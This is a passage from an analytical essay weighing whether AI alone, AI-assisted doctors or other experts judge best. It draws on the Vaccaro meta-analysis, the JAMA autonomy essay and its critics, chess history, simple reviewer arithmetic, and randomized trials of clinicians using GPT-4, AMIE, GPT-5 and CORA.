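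The maximum grade of 7 may partly explain the result in the writing study. But support agents have no cap on the number of problems they can solve per hour, and the top fifth still showed no significant gain on that measure. Scores on the shoe tasks also had room to rise, since even consultants with GPT-4 averaged less than 6 out of 10.

Grouping the studies by what the user has to do with the AI's output makes their results easier to reconcile. A press release or a reply to a customer can often go out as the AI wrote it, so a weak worker can match a strong one by copying. The Kenyan owners had to choose which advice to follow and then carry it out, which they couldn't do by copying. The consultant in the brand case had to notice that the AI's answer conflicted with the interviews, even though the task looked like one where copying would work. The way researchers measured success fits this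 pattern too. A grader may reward a fluent document even if its advice is bad, while a business that follows the advice can lose money.

This would also explain why it matters how people use AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an experiment in which skilled creative workers produced worse material when AI did most of the writing, because they stuck too closely to its draft. When AI only gave feedback, their work didn't suffer, and less skilled workers improved.

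The explanation was fitted after the fact to about ten experiments, which differ in their AI models, countries and definitions of a strong performer. "The best" means the top fifth in the support studies and the top half among the consultants, neither of which is very exclusive. A better test would recruit people with outstanding long-term records and let them take as long as they liked. On half of the tasks they could hand in the AI's answer unchanged, and on the other half they would have to choose among its suggestions. If the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows because people copy the AI, these recruits should gain on the first kind of task only when the AI alone is better than they are.

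## The view that AI alone will outdo the expert who uses it

If an AI is better than an expert at a task, the expert may make its answers worse by changing some of them. Some writers conclude that the best medical judgments will soon come from AI working alone.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a much-discussed opinion essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues for this view. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the online clinic Curai Health. They reject Wachter's forecast that doctors with AI will provide the highest tier of care. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people at a task, it is also better than people working with AI, so a doctor who tries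 to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. AI could still raise the ceiling of the doctor's judgment, but the doctor and AI together would not do better than AI alone.

Their claim covers five mental tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They say language models already match or outperform doctors on all five, and they expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

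The Khoslas stand to profit if the essay is right. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he discloses an investment in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded and says that doctors there supervise AI assistants. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check how the essay selects its evidence, but little reason to doubt its main support, a meta-analysis by researchers who declare no competing interests.

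### What happened in 106 experiments

That meta-analysis, which also described the hotel-review and bird-picture experiments, is by Vaccaro and colleagues and pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 effects. The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

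| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

The −0.23 has a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows matter most to the essay. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was stronger, people with AI still did much better than people alone (by 0.74) but fell well short of the AI alone.

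Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision. Someone with the final say can match her own unaided score by ignoring the AI, so if she is better than the AI, any good advice she accepts raises her score. To match a stronger AI, she would have to give up her own answer in most disagreements, and people often don't. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay cites research in which people, and highly trained experts most of all, override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

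The results are weaker evidence of what will happen as AI improves, because they come from different experiments on different tasks, not from one task tracked as the AI got better at it. They also vary greatly, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of that variation, so the average is of little use in predicting the result at any particular clinic.

The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. About 85 percent of the effects came from decisions among fixed options, such as whether a review is fake, and there the combination fell short by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, it came out ahead by 0.19, though that gain rests on only 34 effects and could be chance. Choosing between "benign" and "malignant" is a decision among fixed options, but writing a treatment plan for a patient with four illnesses may be closer to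 creating something.

Nearly all the experiments also had the person and the AI each judge the whole case. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a small average gain, but the interval is wide enough to include both a substantial loss and a large gain. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against having a weaker judge review a stronger one's judgments, but hardly any evidence about dividing the work.

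The studies are also old. Emanuel and his co-authors set aside another meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. By that standard, most of the 106 experiments are out of date too. They could reply that old experiments still show what happens when one side is stronger, even if they can't show how strong today's AI is. The newer figures mostly support them. *AutoAnalysis*, the continuously updated meta-analysis, also found that people using generative AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using language models did not always beat the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

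The essay's other main support is *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 52 studies in clinical settings. AI improved clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely achieved synergy. Medical Economics treats this as much the same conclusion Vaccaro and colleagues reached, but it is weaker, because a doctor with AI who fails to beat the AI alone may still match it, and so do no harm.

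Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as the studies of office work would suggest. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This weakens the case for hospitals hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to her own. But the finding may not apply to the hybrid confirmation tree, where a second doctor settles any disagreement, because in these studies the same clinician had to decide whether to change her mind.

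### Chess teams

Supporters of this view often point to chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer, a format he called advanced chess. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers.

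Medical Economics, in its account of the essay, gives 2005 as the last year in which an unaided human beat an unaided computer. This can be true only of strong programs, since a decent club player can still beat a weak one. The date fits a November 2005 game in which the grandmaster Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, usually cited as the last human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. The article also says that by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best human-AI teams. That date is less certain, because no famous match marks the change and games at this level mostly end in draws, which would hide a small human contribution.

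By 2005 the strongest chess programs were already better than almost any human, yet people working with programs still won. Chess therefore supports the prediction that AI alone eventually outperforms people using AI, but it is evidence against the idea that people become a burden as soon as AI overtakes them. If the 2017 date is roughly right, people could still improve on the programs' play for a decade or more after being overtaken. The amateurs who won in 2005 were much weaker players than grandmasters, but they were good at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply and which program to believe.

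A chess program also has complete information about the position, whereas an AI that reads a patient's file has only what somebody wrote down, and some of that may be wrong. A commenter on Prasad's post argues that doctors add nothing in many studies because the case descriptions are already accurate, which leaves doctors nothing to correct.

### When a reviewer helps

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. He says that doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI gets, the more likely a doctor's change is to be a mistake.

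A little arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose a doctor reviews every answer that an AI gives. She catches half of its errors and puts them right, but she also overturns 3 percent of its right answers. These are the results, in percentage points, for three AIs of different quality:

| | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 2% | AI wrong on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
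| Errors she catches | +5.0 | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| Right answers she overturns | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| AI with reviewer | 92.3 | 96.1 | 97.0 |

She is equally good at reviewing in all three columns. A better AI just gives her fewer errors to catch and slightly more right answers to spoil. If the AI's error rate is *e*, she catches a share *c* of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers, then she improves accuracy only when

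*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

With her rates, the two sides are equal when the AI is wrong on about 5.7 percent of cases. If the AI is wrong less often than that, she lowers its accuracy.

The expert's unaided accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who would do far worse than the AI if she worked alone can still improve its results if she is good at telling its mistakes from its right answers. An AI can be better than people at a task and still make mistakes that they easily spot, so the essay's rule can't hold in every case, even if it describes most experiments so far.

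The least realistic part of the example is that she keeps overturning 3 percent of right answers however good the AI gets. With the second AI, she would overturn about 39 answers in every thousand and be right about only ten of them. If she found that out, she would presumably become more cautious. To do no worse than the AI alone while still catching half of its errors, she could overturn at most about one right answer in 100 from the second AI, and one in 2,000 from the third. Few people are that reliable, and a doctor who rarely learns how her cases turned out is unlikely to become so.

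She also doesn't have to review every case. Suppose the second AI flags the 100 cases in every thousand where its confidence is lowest, and 12 of its 20 errors are among them. If she reviews only those, at the same rates as before, she corrects six errors and changes between two and three right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 98.0 to 98.3 percent, whereas reviewing every case would lower it to 96.1 percent. This depends on the AI's confidence tending to be lower when it is wrong. It also leaves the other eight errors unchecked by a human, which would be a serious problem if those were the dangerous ones.

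### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy weights every error equally, but some errors harm patients more than others. With the second AI, the reviewer prevents ten errors in every thousand cases and causes about 29. Her review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong overturn.

In cancer screening, an expert who reviews the AI's readings could easily do more good than harm, even if she wrongly overturns more of them than she corrects. If the AI overlooks a tumor, the patient may die of it, while a reviewer who wrongly calls a clear scan suspicious may cause only a second scan and a week of worry. But a reviewer can also dismiss a tumor that the AI correctly found. If most of her wrong overturns are of this kind, they do as much harm as the errors she catches would have done, and she does more harm than good. A hospital could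 deal with this by letting reviewers add suspicious findings but not remove them.

An anonymous referee raised a similar objection to an early draft of the meta-analysis, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee agreed that AI often beats people on average, but wrote that people stay involved in high-stakes work because of worries about rare failures, and that in software even a 0.1 percent error rate can be crippling. In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare but very serious errors, even if AI is more accurate on average.

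If an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a missed error would have to be about 60 times as harmful as a wrong overturn to justify human review. Some missed errors are that harmful, such as a fatal dose compared with a prescription that arrives an hour late. The argument for review then depends on the reviewer catching half of the AI's errors, which occur once in a thousand cases, and an average accuracy score can't show whether she does.

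Doctors disagree about whether to rely on this kind of checking. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a dependable failsafe. In their example, an AI flags a thyroid nodule as probably cancerous when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to needless treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may be harmed if the AI was right. She therefore has reasons to go along with the AI that are unrelated to whether it is correct.

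### Replies from doctors

The physician Sumant Ranji objects to what the studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points out that decades of efforts to improve hospitals often tracked whether staff followed recommended steps, and staff could do better on those measures without their patients getting healthier. Ranji thinks research on AI is repeating the mistake, because most of it scores separate steps, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and much of it uses simulated patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

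This is a strong objection to the essay's forecast, and Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. But nobody in the Kenyan trial got care from AI alone. The clinicians used AI to support their own decisions, so the result counts at least as much against the view that doctors with AI will provide the best care.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replies that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks." He told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't practicing medicine, and that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also objected that some of the essay's studies are simulations and some contradict its conclusions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), which summarized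 a *Wired* report.

The objections about evidence bear directly on who judges better, but the remark about tasks mostly doesn't. The essay's claim covers only five tasks, and a doctor could do worse than AI on all five and still be needed for other reasons, such as accountability. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the argument of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that doctors must answer for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. If keeping a doctor in charge turns out to reduce accuracy, somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for accountability.

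In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter concedes that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he compares doctors to a hotel doorman, who does more than open the door, as the hotel may discover after replacing him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They compare keeping doctors in charge to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when driverless cars would kill fewer people.

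### The facts in dispute

Wachter disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about whether AI can gather the facts of a case by itself. Wachter says patients usually don't know which details matter, and he cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it read a prepared description. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. They also point to studies in which AI took better histories than doctors did, or collected the facts from real patients. If AI can do this reliably in ordinary practice, doctors lose one of their main remaining advantages.

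It is also unclear how often experts are right when the AI is wrong. In the study that pooled doctors with language models, a single doctor was right in about a third of such cases, but the models were older. The view that AI will improve the best experts depends on that share staying high as AI gets better, and on experts recognizing those cases. Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap between doctors and AI to widen, partly because they think doctors who rely on AI will lose skill.

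If AI alone is already consistently better than the best experts, the economists' view could be true only if experts refused to follow the AI.

All three views might be right at different times. An AI that is weaker than the best experts mostly helps their weaker colleagues. One that is about as good as the best experts, but makes different mistakes, can help them too, if they can tell when it is wrong. Once its errors are rare enough, a person who reviews every answer does more harm than good. In chess, the middle period seems to have lasted ten or twenty years. It could be longer in medicine, because doctors can find out things that aren't in the patient's file, or shorter, because AI is improving so quickly.

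## Do doctors judge better with AI, or only faster?

Medicine offers some of the best tests of these views, because several trials have scored doctors without AI, doctors with AI and the AI alone on the same cases. In most of these trials, doctors judge better with AI but save little time, and the AI alone judges better than doctors using it.

### Four trials with all three scores

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use ordinary references, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.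 Doctors with GPT-4 weren't detectably faster either. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance, scored 92 percent.

So the doctors had access to much better answers than their own and gained almost nothing. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Other proposed explanations are that they clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

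The scoring may also have favored GPT-4. Each case was worth 19 points, and 15 of those were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly. Only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The same group ran a second trial on decisions about treatment and testing, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by accident. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025), 92 doctors worked on five cases that had no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent, and those without it scored 35.7 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, but it answered each case only five times, so its true average could be several points above or below that of the assisted doctors.

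Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their higher scores therefore can't have come from saved time, but the extra time may explain part of the difference. The graders also gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones. Because GPT-4 writes at length, doctors who used it may have scored higher partly by writing more.

Google's study *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors diagnosed better with AI without taking more time. Twenty doctors worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each doctor first listed possible diagnoses with no help. For each case, one doctor then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while another could also use AMIE, Google's medical language model. Both took about seven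 minutes.

Before getting any help, the doctors listed the correct diagnosis in about a third of cases. That rose to 44.4 percent with search and 51.7 percent with AMIE. AMIE alone listed it in 59.1 percent, even though it was given only the text of each case, while the doctors also had the images and tables.

But the doctors barely got better at picking the correct diagnosis from their lists, putting it first in 25.2 percent of cases with AMIE and 24.3 percent with search. AMIE mostly helped them think of diseases they would have left out. That is useful, because a doctor can't test for a disease she hasn't thought of, but it is a smaller improvement in judgment than readers might infer from the gap between 44.4 and 51.7 percent. Seven minutes is also very little time for a case that a journal published because it was hard, so the trial can't show whether the doctors could have found the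 same diagnoses without AMIE if they'd had more time.

The fourth trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same six cases as the first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both sets of diagnoses. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment first, while others had to commit to their own answers before seeing it.

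Doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 90. Chance could explain both the difference between the two orders and the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI.

The new workflow probably helped these doctors gain more than those in the first trial, since everyone had to paste the case into the AI and could see a structured comparison of its analysis with their own. They had also used AI more, with only 8 percent new to generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the first trial by the researchers' count. A better model doesn't explain the larger gain, because GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the first trial.

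AI improved doctors' conclusions as well as making their lists more thorough. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose by about 15 points after they saw the AI's view, more than twice the rise in the overall score. It rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Much of the benefit came from improving poor answers, and Everett and colleagues conclude that AI raised the floor of performance. The scale left little room to show improvement in strong answers, because doctors had already earned full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 61 of about 146 cases.

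Letting the doctor answer first had an unexpected drawback, because the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses. It had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own, but in a sample of cases its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time if it had seen them, and 3 percent if it hadn't. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less able to correct the doctor's mistakes, so a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the doctor and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.

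### Specialists with newer models

Most doctors in those trials were generalists, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses per case, and they included the right one 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent with it. They took about as long either way. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent.

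The doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. They very rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Automation neglect therefore accounted for far more of these specialists' wrong answers than automation bias did.

The 20-point gain probably overstates what AI adds to ordinary practice, because the doctors without AI had no other resources to use instead. Comparing the assisted doctors with their own first answers would overstate it further. They scored only 25.4 percent before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, well below the doctors who never got AI. They may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming.

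In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions before and after seeing answers from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. Twenty of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after training. The group's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

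The paper's counts also show how much the doctors and CORA could have corrected each other:

| Right before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 473 |
| CORA only | 171 |
| Doctor only | 48 |
| Neither | 44 |
| Total | 736 |

CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5 percent, so the assisted doctors did worse than the AI. But the doctors had been right on 48 of the 92 answers that CORA got wrong. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have scored 94 percent. Some of the 48 were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but experienced doctors clearly had knowledge that this AI lacked.

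The doctors often failed to settle on the right answer when only they or CORA had it. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they were right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when they thought one of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer.

The version of CORA in this experiment ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model. With GPT-5, CORA correctly answered 93 percent of a larger set of similar questions. The two sets aren't quite comparable, but a perfect combination of these doctors and the weaker model would have done about as well as the stronger model alone.

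The last column of this table gives the doctors' gain as a share of the AI's lead over them. If doctors score 60 unaided and 70 with an AI that scores 80 alone, their gain is half of the AI's lead.

| Trial | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Treatment and testing, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 91% |
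| Difficult published cases, AMIE (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 50% |
| Diagnosis, AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 75 | 85 | 87 | 83% |
| Diagnosis, AI second (Everett and colleagues) | 75 | 82 | 87 | 58% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 51% |
| Skin disease, CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71% |

In every row, assisted doctors fall between unaided doctors and the AI, so all but the first trial show augmentation and none shows synergy. Other studies found the same order. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzed 8,723 judgments by clinicians in six settings, and in all six they did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a model for rare diseases substantially improved doctors' performance, but they still did worse than the model alone.

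Doctors with AMIE or GPT-5 took as long as the others and judged better, which counts against the claim that AI only saves doctors time. The results also fit the prediction that AI alone will outperform a doctor who uses it. The optimists can point out that the doctors could have corrected half of CORA's errors. But no trial here gave unaided doctors unlimited time or picked out the best doctors in advance, so these trials can't settle whether AI raises the ceiling of expert judgment.

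*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the AI's advice strongly affected how accurately doctors diagnosed radiology cases. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a detectable gain over no AI. Disappointing trial results may therefore reflect a poor format more than the limits of the doctor or the model.

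### Faster diagnosis and lighter workloads

One trial found a gain only in speed. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three cases of rheumatic disease. Some doctors used Prof. Valmed, a medical language model that European regulators have cleared for sale, and the others used their usual resources. Doctors with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for doctors without the model.

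Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3 percent, the score a system would get by always solving one of the three cases. Doctors who copied it would have finished sooner but been no more accurate than doctors who looked things up. We therefore can't infer much from the trial about what a stronger AI would do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on rheumatology cases. Those with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. But students are far from the ceiling of expert judgment, so this result is weak evidence that AI can raise it.

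The Prof. Valmed trial also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Doctors in the AI group scored 22 percent before using the system, and without a control group the researchers would have credited it with an 11-point gain. The doctors' average confidence also rose, from 39 to 57 percent, far above their accuracy.

The best evidence that AI can save doctors time without reducing accuracy comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in the Swedish MASAI trial. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and sent each scan to one or two radiologists based on its estimated risk. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44 percent reduction in reading work.

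The main measure was *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

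Sensitivity can rise even if interval cancers hardly fall. The rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of about 1.4, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced later or never caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

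MASAI compares two ways of running a screening program, so it can't show whether any radiologist's judgment improved. The AI may have pointed a radiologist to a tumor she would have missed. But screening could also improve if radiologists read no better than before and the hospital just used its second readings on the riskiest scans. The trial had no AI-alone group either. These gaps may not matter much to a hospital, because it got at least equally good screening with much less work.

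### Which doctors gain

The economists' view predicts that weaker doctors gain more from AI than the best ones. In the largest direct test, now mainly of historical interest, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*). The radiologists' accuracy without AI did not predict who gained from it, and neither did their years of experience, specialization in chest imaging or experience with AI tools.

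The researchers measured each radiologist's skill on one set of scans and her gain from AI on another to avoid regression to the mean. When they used the same scans for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain significantly more than stronger ones.

However, nobody gained much overall. The half of the radiologists who benefited more improved by about 0.5 points on a 100-point error scale, and the other half got worse by about 0.4. The quality of the AI's predictions mattered more than who was using them, and wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate. But a modern AI that helps doctors much more could easily help some kinds of doctor more than others.

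Comparisons by seniority avoid picking people by a lucky score, but they have other weaknesses. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared residents, who are still in specialist training, with fully qualified consultants. With AI, the share of cancers detected rose from 56.9 to 61.6 percent for junior residents, from 55.4 to 64.1 percent for senior residents, and from 68.5 to 70.5 percent for consultants. The consultants' increase could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gain of up to 6.4 points, which is more than the junior residents gained. Even with AI, the residents detected fewer cancers than the consultants did without it.

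Reviews of AI for reading scans mostly find that junior doctors gain more than senior ones, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues found across clinical settings. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, the least experienced readers usually improve most at finding broken bones. Experts gain less accuracy, although AI can help them spot subtle injuries and sometimes read faster. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, juniors with AI still did worse than seniors with AI.

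Some of this evidence comes from very few readers or studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* concludes that less experienced readers tend to gain more, but many of its studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on detecting lung nodules, only one study reported results for senior radiologists, who had 5 to 25 years of experience. AI raised the share of nodules they found by 11 percentage points, a large gain for experts, though juniors in other studies gained about 17.

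With language models, it is harder to detect a difference in how much junior and senior doctors gain. In the first GPT-4 trial, neither residents nor attendings (fully qualified doctors) improved detectably. Years of experience made no significant difference in the "teammate" trial, and the kidney specialists' gains didn't vary detectably with experience either. All of these trials were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

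Seniority seems to matter less here, perhaps because of the AI's quality. GPT-5 did so much better than most doctors on the kidney cases that both juniors and seniors had plenty to gain, like the invented workers with the stronger AI.

Specialists also improved in a trial using real patients' records. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the test results of 107 people who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with a newer version of AMIE and one without. Subspecialists in these diseases then graded the assessments without knowing who had used AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1 percent of assessments with AMIE and 24.3 percent without it.

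The cardiologists could also correct the AI. In one case, two measurements of how well a heart was pumping differed, and AMIE, which didn't have the dates, concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. In another case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it.

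This is good evidence that AI can help specialists in a difficult area just outside their own expertise. It doesn't show whether AI can raise the ceiling of the field, because the subspecialists who set the standard never used AMIE. A trial that gave AI to the subspecialists would be a better test, though it would need graders who could recognize an answer better than their own. Checking answers against later results, such as a genetic test or a biopsy, could solve part of that problem.

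### How far AI alone has moved

AI's own scores on the written treatment cases rose much more from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1 than doctors' scores did with GPT-4's help. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1 in six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that o1 scored 89 percent on treatment decisions, while doctors scored 34 percent. GPT-4 had scored 43.7 percent on cases from the same series. On diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97 percent and doctors scored 74 percent.

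The December 2024 preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The version that *Science* published in April 2026 dropped the word "superhuman." By then o1 was well behind the best models, so these scores probably understate what AI alone can now do on such cases.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's letter about the study, argues that the 55-point gap on treatment decisions can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. That seems right if the scoring worked as it did in the GPT-4 trial, where a long list of reasonable points earned more credit than a short one and wrong points carried no penalty. A busy doctor might write down only the three steps she would take, while a model lists fifteen.

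In other experiments, the AI gathers some of the information itself. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarizes one in which AMIE and 20 primary care doctors questioned actors who played patients. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one in 90 percent of cases, and the doctors' did in 76 percent. All communication was typed, which was unfamiliar to the doctors and prevented them from examining anyone. In another experiment, an AI agent worked through simulated emergency records, ordering tests as it went, and correctly diagnosed 87.8 percent of patients, compared with 78.1 percent for doctors.

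### Written cases and real patients

The AI's lead looks smaller in real emergency records than in the written tests where it led by the most. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two attending doctors on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, at three stages of care. At the first stage, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the doctors, according to epocrates. Reviewers judged the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

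A lead of 12 to 17 points is still large, and it was greatest when the least information was available. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital, the best models diagnosed 86 to 90 percent correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for junior doctors. But in both studies the AI worked from records that hospital staff had already written, and its answers didn't affect anyone's care. The results can show that AI interprets real patients' files well, but not that patients would do better if doctors used it.

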